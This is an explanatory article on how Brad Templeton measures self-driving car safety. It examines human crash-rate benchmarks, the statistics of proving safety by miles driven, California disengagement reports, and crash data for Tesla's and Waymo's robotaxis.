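# Brad Templeton on measuring robocar safety and how safe is safe enough

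## Brad Templeton and the crash rate of human drivers

Brad Templeton is a software entrepreneur who writes about robocars, his term for cars that drive themselves without human supervision, on his own site, on his blog Brad Ideas and at Forbes. He often discusses how to measure whether a robocar is safe and how safe it must be before it carries the public. In January 2011 he announced, in Brad Ideas' *Working on Robocars at Google*, that he had become a consultant to Google's car project, which later became Waymo. He wrote that the work was under a non-disclosure agreement and that he neither set policy nor spoke for Google, though he was a long-standing friend of its founders. According to a University of British Columbia (UBC) biography, he advised the team for two years. In *Speaking on Robocars*, Templeton also lists work for Starship, which makes delivery robots, and advice to the chief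 executives of Cruise and Zoox, two of Waymo's rivals, when they were founding their companies.

He has money in the field too. In October 2020 he praised Waymo's first detailed crash report in a Brad Ideas post, *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety*, and a commenter asked how much Waymo and Google stock he held. Templeton answered that his holdings were his own business and too small to affect his opinion, and that he disclosed the potential conflict at Forbes because Forbes requires it. He added that he invests in things he thinks are good, and "I don't say they are good because I invested in them." So readers know that he has a financial interest but not how large it is. This matters little for his figures on human drivers, which anyone can recompute from public totals, but it matters more for his judgement of how much risk the public should accept.

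### A yardstick in miles

A count of robocar crashes means little without a human benchmark, the crash rate expected of human drivers over the same distance on comparable roads. Templeton gave his fullest version of this benchmark in the October 2020 post. Waymo had reported on 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, and he estimated how many crashes of each severity a good human driver would have had over that distance. Dividing the miles by each count gives the miles between crashes at that severity.

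| Event | Expected in 6.1 million miles | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| Any contact | 40–60 | 100,000–150,000 |
| Insurance claim | 22–27 | 225,000–275,000 |
| Police-reported crash | 12 | 510,000 |
| Injury crash | 6 | 1 million |
| Death | 0.08 | 80 million |

When another reader asked for his sources, Templeton pointed to government and insurance reports, Waymo's research and studies of everyday driving. He wrote that Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year and have about 6 million crashes that police record, 12 million that insurers know of and perhaps 30 million in all. Those totals work out to one crash per 500,000, 250,000 and 100,000 miles, which is close to the figures in the table. They are averages for all drivers, including drunk ones, so the "good driver" in his post is an average driver, and a sober, careful one would crash less often.

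The injury row is the weakest. *The Numbers*, Templeton's page of road statistics, lists 1.8 million injury accidents a year, or one per 1.7 million miles. At that rate, 6.1 million miles would bring fewer than four injury crashes. The 3 million injuries a year that he cited to the reader would give six, but one crash can injure several people. Allowing for unreported injury crashes would close most of the gap, but he did not mention doing so.

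Another flaw makes human drivers look better than they are. Dividing all crashes by all miles counts a two-car collision once, although it involved two drivers, while a robocar company logs every crash involving any of its cars. The fair comparison uses crashed vehicles per mile, as Waymo does on its safety page. The human crash rate also varies by location. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles on the Phoenix streets where it operates and 6.71 in San Francisco. Templeton allowed for some of this in 2020, when he wrote that the human rate in suburban Phoenix might be a half or a third of the rate in tougher places.

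Templeton's figures have also changed over the years, mostly for minor crashes. *Regulating Robocar Safety*, an older page from when Google had reported 700,000 test miles, gave one accident of any type per 250,000 miles, including unreported parking-lot dings. In January 2016, the Brad Ideas post *Google releases detailed intervention rates* gave 250,000 miles as the insurers' figure and put contact of any kind at perhaps once per 100,000 miles. In a January 2026 Forbes article, quoted in the forum thread *Self-driving expert on statistics for Waymo, Tesla*, he put minor crashes at one per 150,000 miles. His figure for police-reported crashes stayed at one per 500,000 miles from 2016 to 2026.

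### Crashes nobody reports

Estimates for the most minor crashes vary because nobody has a full count. A driver who clips a kerb or touches another bumper while parking may not report it. Insurers learn of a crash only when somebody files a claim, and police learn of even fewer. To count the rest, researchers run naturalistic driving studies, which record ordinary people's daily driving. These studies cover only a sample of drivers, which is why Templeton called his figure of 30 million hard to pin down.

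The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that damage only property, according to Waymo's page, though the same page elsewhere gives the second figure as 69.7%. An earlier NHTSA estimate supports Templeton's middle rows. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock for the research institute RAND, used it to raise the human rate from 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles to 382 in total, or from one crash per 526,000 miles to one per 262,000. These rates are very close to Templeton's figures for police reports and insurance claims. There is no similar estimate to check his any-contact row against.

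Robocars do not have this gap, because their sensors register light touches and NHTSA requires companies to report any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used the crash narratives of driverless-capable cars to judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes. Comparing a robocar company's full list with police-reported human crashes will therefore make the robocars look four or five times worse than they are.

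Press coverage shows how much the choice of row matters. Fortune (2026) put Tesla's robotaxis in Austin at about one crash per 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes. That is four times the human rate by Tesla's own benchmark of one minor collision per 229,000 miles, and almost nine times the human rate by the figure of one crash per 500,000 miles. Against Templeton's any-contact row, the nearest match to what companies must report, it is 1.8 to 2.6 times the human rate.

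### Why deaths are too rare to test for

Few deaths go unrecorded, and Templeton's rate fits recent data well. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* cites NHTSA's count of 39,254 deaths in 2024, or 1.19 per 100 million miles, which is one per 84 million. But deaths are so rare that years of driving by a test fleet can provide almost no evidence about its death rate.

A short calculation shows how long it would need. Suppose a car kills at a constant rate of r deaths per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is

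(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).

To rule out the rate r with 95% confidence, the run must be long enough that a car that bad would get through it cleanly only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

n ≈ 3/r.

For a rate of one death per 80 million miles, n is 240 million miles without a death. For freeways, where Templeton puts the human rate at one death per 180 million miles, n is 540 million miles.

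The 95% is the probability that the test would catch a car that bad, not the probability that a car which passes is safe. Cars safer than human drivers would also often fail. Human drivers would cause three deaths on average in 240 million miles. A car twice as safe would average 1.5 and would finish the run without a death only 22% of the time. A car five times as safe would do so 55% of the time. After a single death, the distance needed for the same confidence rises to about 380 million miles.

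Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation with the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles without a death. They also calculated that estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths, and so 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the fleet is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles, but a test of that length would detect such an improvement only half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it (80% power) requires 11 billion miles. They ran the same calculations for injuries and crashes.

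| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than humans, after a run with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Own rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than humans, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the first distance in the deaths column and about 500 years to cover the last. If the cars were only 5% safer than humans, the distance would grow to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock called even these numbers optimistic because they had treated the human rate as known and fixed, but it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release and must add simulation,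 scenario tests and other methods.

The site Driverless Future objects that such calculations use deaths when they should use fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people. The correction is around 9% for deaths and larger for injuries. Counting injury crashes instead of injured people raises the required injury-free distance from 3.9 million miles to 5.4 million.

Commercial service has since changed how long it takes to drive that many miles. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, its term for miles with no human behind the wheel. That is more than Templeton's 240 million and just under RAND's 275 million, and Waymo reached it through passenger service rather than testing beforehand. Whether those miles count as free of deaths again depends on the definition. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, describes a crash in January 2025 in which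 a human driver hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco at 98 miles per hour and killed someone in one of them. That car bumped an empty Waymo waiting at the same red light.

### Acceptable risk in place of proof

Templeton has never accepted the RAND study as a guide to policy. In Brad Ideas' *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, he wrote that it "incorrectly claims you need to drive billions of miles to prove it". He replied more fully in his October 2020 post, arguing that society needs to know that the risk from robocars is acceptably low, rather than have proof that they are safe. He granted that 6.1 million miles could not show a lower death rate than humans have. But he thought the risk that Waymo's cars were too dangerous was now low enough to accept, and that if he was wrong, people would find out fairly quickly, while the harm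 was still small. He pointed out that people who speed impose more risk than this on everyone around them to arrive a minute sooner.

The word "incorrectly" is unfair, because the arithmetic is sound and Templeton had used a version of it himself. In *Regulating Robocar Safety* he dismissed the idea of driving each new piece of software for 10 million hours to see whether it caused fewer than the five deaths expected from human drivers. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in, and did not say that the public should wait for billions of miles. They also noted that a weaker standard, requiring only that robocars be not much worse than humans, might take fewer miles. Templeton's real quarrel is with people who took the study as a reason to delay. Some people still use it to question mileage comparisons. In December 2025, Schneier on Security's *AI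 vs. Human Drivers* cited it as an argument for finding other metrics.

Templeton's point about small fleets is a good one, and the 3/r rule shows how far it holds. A run of 6.1 million miles without a death rules out only death rates worse than one per 2 million miles, which is about 40 times the human rate. But if Waymo's cars had been that dangerous, there would have been about three deaths in the next 6 million miles, and the company would surely have had to stop early on.

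A moderately dangerous fleet takes much longer to detect. A fleet that kills at twice the human rate would cause about six deaths in 240 million miles, where human drivers would cause three, but a fleet exactly as safe as humans would have six or more about 8% of the time by chance. Telling the two apart, with the statistical power Kalra and Paddock asked for, takes roughly 700 million miles and about 18 deaths, nine more than human drivers would have caused. Templeton could fairly say that nine extra deaths are few compared with some 40,000 a year on American roads. But "fairly quickly" is wrong for a fleet like this, and he names no level at which the risk would become unacceptable. The software also changes with every release, so some of the miles would come from older versions of the car.

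Templeton was confident in 2020 because of Waymo's record on lesser crashes. Waymo had also had no deaths, but 6.1 million miles was too short a distance to tell much about its death rate. Others had proposed judging safety by lesser crashes as soon as the RAND study came out. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will still protect people whether a human or a computer is driving. By his reading of RAND's graph, a million miles might then be enough. Martyn Thomas (2016) replied that this holds only if robocars meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often.

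The shortcut also assumes that robocars have about as many minor crashes for each fatal one as people do, and Templeton has given a reason to doubt it. He wrote in January 2016 that human crashes often need two things to go wrong at once, such as a driver glancing at the radio just as the traffic ahead stops. He expected most robocar crashes to come from a single flaw. He worried most about faults the system fails to detect, which in the worst case could send the car into oncoming traffic. A fleet could have very few minor crashes and still have such a fault.

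## Disengagement reports and other counts from supervised cars

A robocar under test carries a safety driver, a trained person who watches the road and takes over when something looks unsafe. Safety drivers prevent most of the crashes that the software would cause, so a test fleet's crash record is a poor measure of how well the software drives by itself. The number of takeovers might be a better one. Since 2014 California has required companies that test on its public roads to report every disengagement, meaning any time the self-driving system switches off and a human takes control, whether or not there was danger.

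Each company reports once a year how many miles its cars drove in autonomous mode and how often they disengaged, with a description of the circumstances. *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* (Bigelow, 2018) gives the results for 2017. Waymo had 63 disengagements in 352,545 miles, or one per 5,596 miles, and Cruise had 105 in 131,676 miles, or one per 1,254. Two years later, according to Claims Journal, Waymo reached 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise 12,221.

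The reports exclude private roads, other states, simulation, driver-assist systems and any service that runs under a deployment permit instead of a testing permit, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), a release from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV also warns against using the reports to compare companies, which is how outsiders have mostly used them.

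### Templeton's objections

Templeton thinks the comparison fails because companies count different things. In *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* (2022), he guessed that teams reporting more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement were trying to count only true safety problems, while teams below that might be counting everything. In the 2017 reports, Bosch and Mercedes-Benz disengaged every one to two and a half miles, although, as Bigelow pointed out, an industry ranking put their partnership third in the field. Bosch explained that its three cars in California were working only on rare, difficult situations. Apple went from about one mile per disengagement to 118 in a single year while sharply cutting its test miles. A change in what it counted or where it drove could explain that as easily as better software.

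Many takeovers also involve no danger. In Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), Templeton wrote that companies train safety drivers to take over if they feel at all uncomfortable, so drivers often take over when the car would have coped. Other disengagements come from the software, which constantly checks itself. When a check fails, other code usually deals with the problem and the drive continues, but during testing a team may prefer to have the car hand over control. Each team decides which warnings are serious enough for that, and a team with a cautious threshold gets a worse score.

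A company that cares about its score therefore has a reason to tell its drivers to wait. Templeton wants drivers to be told to "disengage if anything seems at all scary". Chris Urmson, who once led Google's car team and in 2020 ran its rival Aurora, told Claims Journal that the measure creates an "odd incentive" because drivers feel pressure when deciding whether to step in. Neither man described a case in which a driver had waited too long.

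Templeton's broadest objection, in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (2019), is that the state is measuring how good the prototypes are, when the public interest lies in whether testing is safe. Prototypes make mistakes and safety drivers catch them, and he thought the government had what it needed as long as nobody was getting hurt. In the comments he suggested that, at least in the early years, a robot's owner should pay two or three times what a negligent human would pay for a crash.

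The two questions are harder to separate than he allows, because a worse prototype depends more on the person watching it. He made this point himself in January 2022, when he wrote that Uber's cars needed an intervention about every 13 miles before one of them killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that most people felt this record was far too poor to justify cutting the safety drivers from two to one. A regulator who looked only at injuries would have had no warning before the death.

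### Replaying the takeover

Templeton's preferred remedy is to find out what each takeover prevented. Engineers rebuild the scene in a simulator, let the software keep driving without the takeover, and see what would probably have happened. The safety driver may have worried about nothing, or another road user may have caused the trouble. The car may have been about to do something undesirable but harmless, such as drifting out of its lane with nobody nearby. If it would have hit something, the engineers grade the contact from a touch to a fatality. A takeover that prevented a crash or real danger is a necessary intervention.

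In 2022 he proposed a fuller classification of disengagements. It ranks simulated contacts first, meaning those that simulation shows would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. Breaches of traffic law without contact are second, and software faults that would have led to either are third. Overly cautious driving ranks lower, with a separate class for cars that blocked traffic. The lowest classes are for drivers who took over because of a misplaced worry or to take a break. Waymo's 2020 report on its Phoenix cars also counted simulated contacts alongside real ones.

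Necessary interventions should be much rarer than disengagements. When Waymo reported 11,000 miles per disengagement for 2018, Templeton wrote that Waymo's distance between necessary interventions was much longer, but the company had not published that figure in a long time. Replay also depends on the company's own simulator, which must predict how other drivers would have reacted. Templeton conceded that without audits it would be hard to make sure everybody measured the same way.

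Without replay data, a company's published miles per disengagement still give a lower limit on the miles between necessary interventions, because every necessary intervention is also a disengagement. Templeton reasoned this way in 2022. Cruise had gone from 30,000 to 40,000 miles per disengagement, which he took as real progress, presuming that Cruise was still counting the same way. Waymo's figure had dropped sharply. Waymo blamed its new Jaguar cars, but it had also moved much of its testing from Silicon Valley to San Francisco, and Templeton could not separate the effects of the two changes. He judged that the leading teams were getting close to the human rate for minor crashes.

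That lower limit holds only if safety drivers catch every dangerous moment, and does not cover crashes in which nobody took over. In September and October 2017 Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements. Templeton also argued that Cruise would be unlikely to open a driverless service to the public if it were having a likely crash every 40,000 miles. But this argument relies on the company's own judgement of its readiness, which an outsider would want to check against the figures.

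### California drops the report

People who defended the reports mostly accepted these faults. John Simpson of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog told Bigelow that only California's rules let the public learn what happened when companies used the roads as "their private laboratories". Other states with test fleets, including Arizona and Michigan, did not require these figures, and neither did federal regulators. Jim McPherson, a lawyer specialising in the field, told Claims Journal that some of the industry's complaints were valid but that others came across as "disingenuous", because companies were not adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement. This is a fair reply to firms that complained of missing context when they had that context themselves. It is a weaker reply to Templeton, who wanted more detailed classes.

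Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, up from nearly 2.9 million in 2019, according to the latest totals, released in February 2026. The DMV is now ending disengagement reports under new rules it adopted on 28 April 2026 and announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Some provisions took effect immediately, with others to follow over the next months. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV wrote that it had removed disengagement reporting because it gave no "meaningful safety insights".

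Companies must instead report takeovers made because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably. Precautionary and routine takeovers no longer count. The new rules also require data on hard braking, immobilised cars, crashes and miles driven, and police can issue notices when a robocar breaks traffic law. The February proposal defined a hard-braking event as slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second on a faster road. In 2022, Templeton told a reader that sharp braking, breaches of traffic law and blocked traffic were worth tracking alongside crashes.

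California's replacement count still differs from Templeton's count of necessary interventions because it sorts takeovers by what caused them rather than by what would have happened without them. The new count includes malfunctions that would have been harmless. It might leave out a takeover if the safety driver acted early and the company called it precautionary, even if a replay would have ended in a crash. The change also suits the companies, since the DMV wrote that "stakeholders" had asked for it to avoid burdensome reporting of routine events. The California Teamsters have promised legal action, according to Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), so the rules may still change.

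### Tesla and the 200 perfect drives

Tesla barely appears in the Californian reports. It gave its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) to customers, who supervised it, and told the government that FSD was a driver-assist system, which the law exempts. Templeton called this a loophole. He wrote that Uber had once made the same argument and that the DMV rejected it on the ground that what matters is what a company is trying to build.

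Templeton tested FSD in his own Tesla and gave it an F in *I get and review Tesla FSD* (2022). His video showed a 3.5-mile drive around Apple's headquarters, and he compared the car to someone who runs two red lights, swerves at two obstacles and stalls in crosswalks during a driving test. Readers objected that FSD was an unfinished product for volunteer testers, and that driving on any road without detailed maps was harder than what its rivals were attempting. Templeton answered that Tesla kept announcing that a finished version was close, and that a car should be graded on how it drives, however hard the task. He disclosed that he held shares in Tesla and Google.

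One owner's drives around his own neighbourhood are a small sample, and he did not replay his takeovers, so some may have been unnecessary. A short test cannot show that a car is safe, but a few real near-crashes in 30 miles are enough to show that it is far from ready. A car that matched human drivers, with one minor crash per 100,000 miles, would have about a 0.03% chance of such a crash in that distance.

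The reverse mistake is the subject of his January 2026 Forbes article, quoted in *Self-driving expert on statistics for Waymo, Tesla*. People see a car make 200 perfect drives in a row and conclude that it is nearly finished, he wrote, when it is only 1% of the way. Suppose that a drive is 10 miles long. Two hundred drives are then 2,000 miles, and his human rate of one minor crash per 150,000 miles is one per 15,000 drives, so

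200 / 15,000 ≈ 1.3%.

A run of clean drives is weak evidence of safety, as the formula for its probability, e^(−rn), shows. A car that crashed every 2,000 miles on average would still complete 200 clean drives 37% of the time. A car as good as a human, which is 75 times safer, would do so 99% of the time. It would take 450,000 clean miles, or 45,000 drives, to rule out a crash rate worse than the human one with 95% confidence.

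The 1% therefore measures how much has been shown, not how good the car is. Templeton partly concedes this, adding that Tesla's private version might be almost ready and that outsiders can hardly tell a supervised car that is 99.9% of the way there from one that is 0.1% of the way. A car at 1% also doesn't necessarily have 99% of the work ahead of it. If it crashed every 2,000 miles, its distance between crashes would need to double just over six times to match the human figure.

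He argued that Tesla could settle the question because it has the data. He asked why a company so fond of bold predictions was "shy about data", and accused it of misleading the public with its crash statistics and with chase cars that followed supposedly unsupervised ones. Tesla has since disclosed a little more. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, reported that in February 2026 Tesla was the only company that redacted the details of all its robotaxi crashes. By May it had released 17 crash narratives, which Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduced. The narratives do not cover takeovers that prevented crashes, so they do not answer his question. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported that federal records of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assist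 software were still redacted in November.

### Counting Tesla's robotaxi crashes

The figure of one crash per 57,000 miles for Tesla's Austin robotaxis comes from dividing about 800,000 miles, driven up to January 2026, by the 14 crashes. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, credits it to the news site Electrek. The figure is rough, partly because the mileage is uncertain. Electrek had earlier read a Tesla chart as showing about 500,000 miles by November 2025, but the later estimate assumed 700,000 paid miles by the same month. Paid miles may also leave out driving without passengers, yet at least two of the crashes happened with no passenger aboard. Fourteen crashes is also a small enough count that chance alone could produce it from a true rate anywhere between one crash per 34,000 miles and one per 105,000.

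The narratives show that some of these crashes reveal little about the software. In six of the 17, another vehicle hit a stationary Tesla. In five, the software drove into something, such as a chain, a trailer hitch or a pole. In two more, a remote operator took over because the car was stuck and then drove it into a fence or a barricade. A safety monitor was aboard every time and may have prevented other crashes. The count therefore measures the safety of testing, which is what Templeton wanted California to measure, and it probably makes the software look safer than it is.

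Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. In July it announced more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", evidently not counting minor crashes as notable (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counted three driverless crashes a month in federal data from May to July, then nine in August and six in September.

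| Robotaxi fleet | Crashes | Estimated miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, to November 2025 | 9 | 500,000–700,000 | 56,000–78,000 |
| Mostly with monitors, to January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 |
| Driverless, to September 2026 | 24 | nearly 2 million | about 83,000 |

The fleet was growing fast while the monthly count rose, which could explain the increase that Motorhead interprets as a decline in safety. If both mileage figures are right, the fleet drove about four-fifths of its driverless miles in the ten weeks after Tesla's July announcement. The driverless rate is 1.2 to 1.8 times Templeton's human rate for any contact. With only 24 crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from one per 56,000 miles to one per 130,000, so the data cannot yet show whether the driverless cars crash more or less often than the monitored ones did, or than people do.

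## Waymo's crash record, from his 2020 reading to the 2026 data

Waymo has driven far enough without safety drivers to support firmer conclusions than Tesla's 24 driverless crashes allow. But when Templeton judged its cars ready, in October 2020, nearly all the evidence still came from supervised driving. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists every contact, however light, that Waymo's cars had around Phoenix. The cars drove 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019, but only 65,000 miles, about 1% of the total, with nobody behind the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020. They used roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour and did not drive without safety drivers in heavy rain or dust storms.

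Waymo counted 47 contacts, 18 of them real and 29 from replaying takeovers in simulation.

| Type of contact | Real | Simulated | What usually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 | Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind (15 of 16) |
| Angled | 1 | 14 | Another vehicle failed to give way (11 of 15) |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 | Another vehicle changed lanes into the Waymo (8 of 10) |
| Pedestrian or cyclist | 1 | 2 | The person ran into a stationary Waymo at low speed |
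| Reversing | 1 | 1 | Another vehicle backed into the Waymo |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 | A driver came the wrong way at night |

More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact when replayed in simulation. That implies over 27,000 takeovers, or at least one every 230 miles. Waymo reported one per 13,219 miles to California for the same year, under a narrower definition. The simulated drivers always reacted the same way to the same situation. Schwall and colleagues conceded that some of the 29 simulated contacts might never have happened on the road, and that some harmless replays might have ended in a crash if the other driver had been distracted.

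### How Templeton got to "superhuman"

Waymo's cars averaged about 130,000 miles per contact, in the middle of Templeton's range of 100,000 to 150,000 for human drivers. With only 47 contacts, the true figure could be from 98,000 to 177,000. By contact rate alone, Waymo's cars were about as good as an average driver.

In his post on Brad Ideas, Templeton based his claim of "superhuman" safety on the kinds of contact Waymo's cars had. Waymo blamed other people for nearly all of them, whereas he assumed that human drivers cause about half of theirs. Waymo's cars also never drove off the road or hit a fixed object, either in reality or in simulation. Such crashes account for 27% of deaths on comparable American roads. The contacts were also mild. Waymo expected no injury in 30 of them and rated the other 17 as having at least a 10% chance of a minor injury.

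From that class Templeton estimated fewer than two injuries, where human drivers would have caused about six. He misread the scale, because 10% is the minimum for the class and the worst simulated crash was close to the next class up. Waymo's later injury rate in Phoenix would give 3.4 injury crashes over the same distance, and its human benchmark there would give 12. Both of his figures were therefore about half what they should have been, but the ratio between them was nearly right.

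He concluded that Waymo should open its service to everyone and remove the safety drivers from all its cars. He called waiting "immoral" because he thought every month of delay would lead to more deaths.

### The weaknesses he conceded

Templeton acknowledged that Waymo was judging fault in its own crashes and that the police had never assigned fault in most of them. He picked out several that might be partly Waymo's fault. Resolving doubtful cases against Waymo gives eight: two lane changes into faster or hidden cars, four right turns while another car tried to pass on the right, one hard brake during a left turn, and one collision in which Waymo rear-ended a car that had cut in and braked. He estimated that a human driver would have caused 20 to 30 contacts over the same distance, so this part of his argument holds even if all eight were Waymo's fault.

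He also worried that cautious or odd braking might lead other drivers to hit the cars. He took the overall contact rate as a sign that it did not, but by his own figures, if others caused all 47 contacts, they hit Waymo's cars about twice as often as they hit an average driver. The flaw in his benchmark, which counts a two-car collision once, probably explains this. American police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, and at that ratio other people would cause 30 to 50 contacts for a human driver over 6.1 million miles. The number should be lower on quiet suburban roads, so the 2020 data could not show whether Waymo's braking led others to hit its cars.

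The safety drivers had also avoided collisions that the software would have had. In the head-on case, the simulated Waymo stopped in its lane and the oncoming car hit it at 29 miles per hour. Templeton replied that safety drivers are specially trained and only have to watch for danger, so a first version need not match them. This is fair if the standard is an ordinary driver. Still, the head-on case shows that a car can be blameless in a crash that was avoidable.

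The evidence in 2020 suggested that Waymo's software probably caused far fewer minor crashes than people do on easy roads, which was a narrower claim than Templeton's. Schwall and colleagues wrote that 6.1 million miles was enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor crashes, but not to draw meaningful conclusions about severe ones. Templeton's case for expanding the driverless service gradually was stronger than his case for calling it superhuman, because expansion required only tolerable risk, not proof. But removing every safety driver at once would have meant relying heavily on Waymo's own simulator.

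According to Waymo (2023), its cars had two collisions serious enough to report to police in their first million rider-only miles, which is what Templeton's table predicts for an average human. By October 2023 Waymo had driven 7.1 million miles with three injury crashes, all of which it called minor. Understanding AI's *New data shows Waymo crashes a lot less than human drivers* put the human rate of injury crashes at four to seven times Waymo's, depending on the method. After 21.2 million miles, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*, the cars had been in five crashes that set off an airbag, and Waymo estimated that human drivers would have had 31.

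### Fault, as insurers see it

Insurance claims provide a way to check fault without relying on Waymo's own judgment. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues used data from the reinsurer Swiss Re in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* to count third-party liability claims, in which someone seeks payment from the party they hold responsible. Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims and two injury claims in 25.3 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have had 78 and 26, according to Waymo's announcement, quoted in Human Progress' *Waymo is safer than even the most advanced human driven vehicles*. Waymo's totals are 88% and 92% lower.

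One objection to such comparisons is that Waymo's cars are new, while many people drive old ones. Di Lillo and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison with cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Many of those cars have automatic emergency braking and similar aids (Waymo, 2024). The reductions were nearly the same, at 86% and 90%.

Two injury claims are a small number, and both were still open when Waymo announced the results. Allowing for chance, the true reduction in injury claims could be as low as 72%. Waymo's safety research director, Trent Victor, is an author of both this study and the 2020 report, so the study is not independent of the company. But the claims came from people with a financial reason to blame Waymo. At the study's rate, Waymo would have roughly two property claims in 6.1 million miles, so calling its 2020 record spotless was probably a little generous. Templeton's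 belief that Waymo's cars cause far fewer crashes than people do has held up.

For *Rise of the machines*, three researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also looked at fault. They read the narratives of 64 driverless Waymo crashes that a person might have reported to police, and judged the Waymo to be the main contributor in five and possibly in another five.

### Waymo's own count and the IIHS study

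Waymo publishes a running comparison with human drivers on its safety page, with figures through June 2026. Its own crash data comes from its reports to NHTSA and includes crashes regardless of fault. For the human benchmark, it uses police records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes.

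IIHS used the same federal reports but did the matching differently. Its researchers covered July 2021 to December 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles and people in the same urban areas drove 222 billion. They removed Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and they kept a crash if the answer was "maybe". The 64 crashes they kept put Waymo's rate 68% below the human rate. Counting just the 25 that a person would clearly have reported would put it 88% below.

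| Outcome | Driverless miles | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage claims (Swiss Re) | 25.3 million | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Injury claims (Swiss Re) | 25.3 million | 2 | 26 | 92% |
| Crashes worth reporting to police (IIHS) | 50 million | 64 | 203 | 68% |
| Injury crashes (IIHS) | 50 million | 14 | 74 | 81% |
| Injury crashes (Waymo) | 271.3 million | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
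| Crashes with an airbag deployed (Waymo) | 271.3 million | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Crashes with serious injury or death (Waymo) | 271.3 million | 3 | 58 | 95% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in crash severity. The 68% figure covers many minor crashes, and a robocar has less control over other people hitting it than over its own mistakes. In two-vehicle crashes, IIHS found that Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The second figure is uncertain because it comes from 13 crashes, but it is some evidence against Templeton's worry about odd braking. Waymo reports the same pattern over more miles, with 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer in front-to-rear collisions.

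The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, so the true reduction could be as low as 85%, with chance accounting for the difference. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report, so the count could rise.

The choice of human benchmark matters most in San Francisco. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles. Austin was 3% higher, but with very few crashes. For injury crashes, IIHS uses a human rate of 1.27 per million miles across the San Francisco urban area, while Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes multiplies a rate by about 1.5, so most of the fivefold gap probably comes from the extra weight Waymo gives to dense, crash-prone streets. That adjustment is reasonable for a taxi service, but a reader who distrusts it has reason to put less faith in Waymo's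 90% reduction for the city.

Without the correction for unreported injuries, Waymo's overall reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%. A harsher test compares Waymo's full injury rate, 0.67 per million miles, with the uncorrected and unweighted IIHS human rate of 1.49. Waymo's rate is still about 55% lower, though the cities and years do not match exactly.

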